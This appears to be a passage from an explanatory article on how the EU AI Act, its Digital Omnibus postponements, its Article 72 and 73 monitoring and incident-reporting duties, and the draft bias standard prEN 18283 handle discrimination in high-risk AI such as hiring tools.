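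The conditions are strict. An organization must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also secure the data, limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Two of the conditions could make monitoring harder. If an employer deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a gap, it can't easily check whether the gap returns. The law also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out handing it to an outside auditor. An auditor might instead have to send its tests to the organization and receive totals, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

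### Monitoring duties and their postponement

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful bias. This and most other high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

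A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring tool to new customers. This may discourage vendors from fixing bias, because a major redesign would bring the tool under the full rules.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must actively collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies with the law. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. The original Act would have made the template binding, but the Digital Omnibus made the template voluntary so that providers would have more flexibility.

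Providers must report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the deadline is usually 15 days after the provider or user becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

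The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of incidents that financial companies would have to report. But the reporting period starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident. If an employer's monitoring took 501 days to reveal discrimination and the vendor learned of it then, the vendor could report it two weeks later and still be on time.

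The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It did not formally postpone the articles on monitoring and incidents, but those duties will probably have little practical effect until the same dates in 2027 and 2028. Laws against discrimination still apply in the meantime, as the Facebook rulings show.

### The draft standard on bias

The AI Act doesn't specify which fairness measure a provider must use or how large a gap between groups is allowed. A European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to help answer these questions. Its draft opened for public comment in October 2026, the same month the EU formally recognized the first standard under the Act, which covers quality management. A company that follows a recognized standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

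DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from Germany's standards body, describes the draft as covering ways to measure and treat bias in data, models and whole systems, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording appears to let companies largely decide which differences count, and Napolitano raises the same concern. The vendor of the hiring tool could specify equal false discovery rates and report no unwanted bias, despite the gap in false positive rates.

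Critics may have little time to change the draft. To speed up their work on AI, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote when the consultation on a draft has a positive result. Comments from that consultation are then held over for the next version. If this happens with prEN 18283, even a convincing objection to its approach to fairness would not affect the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed.
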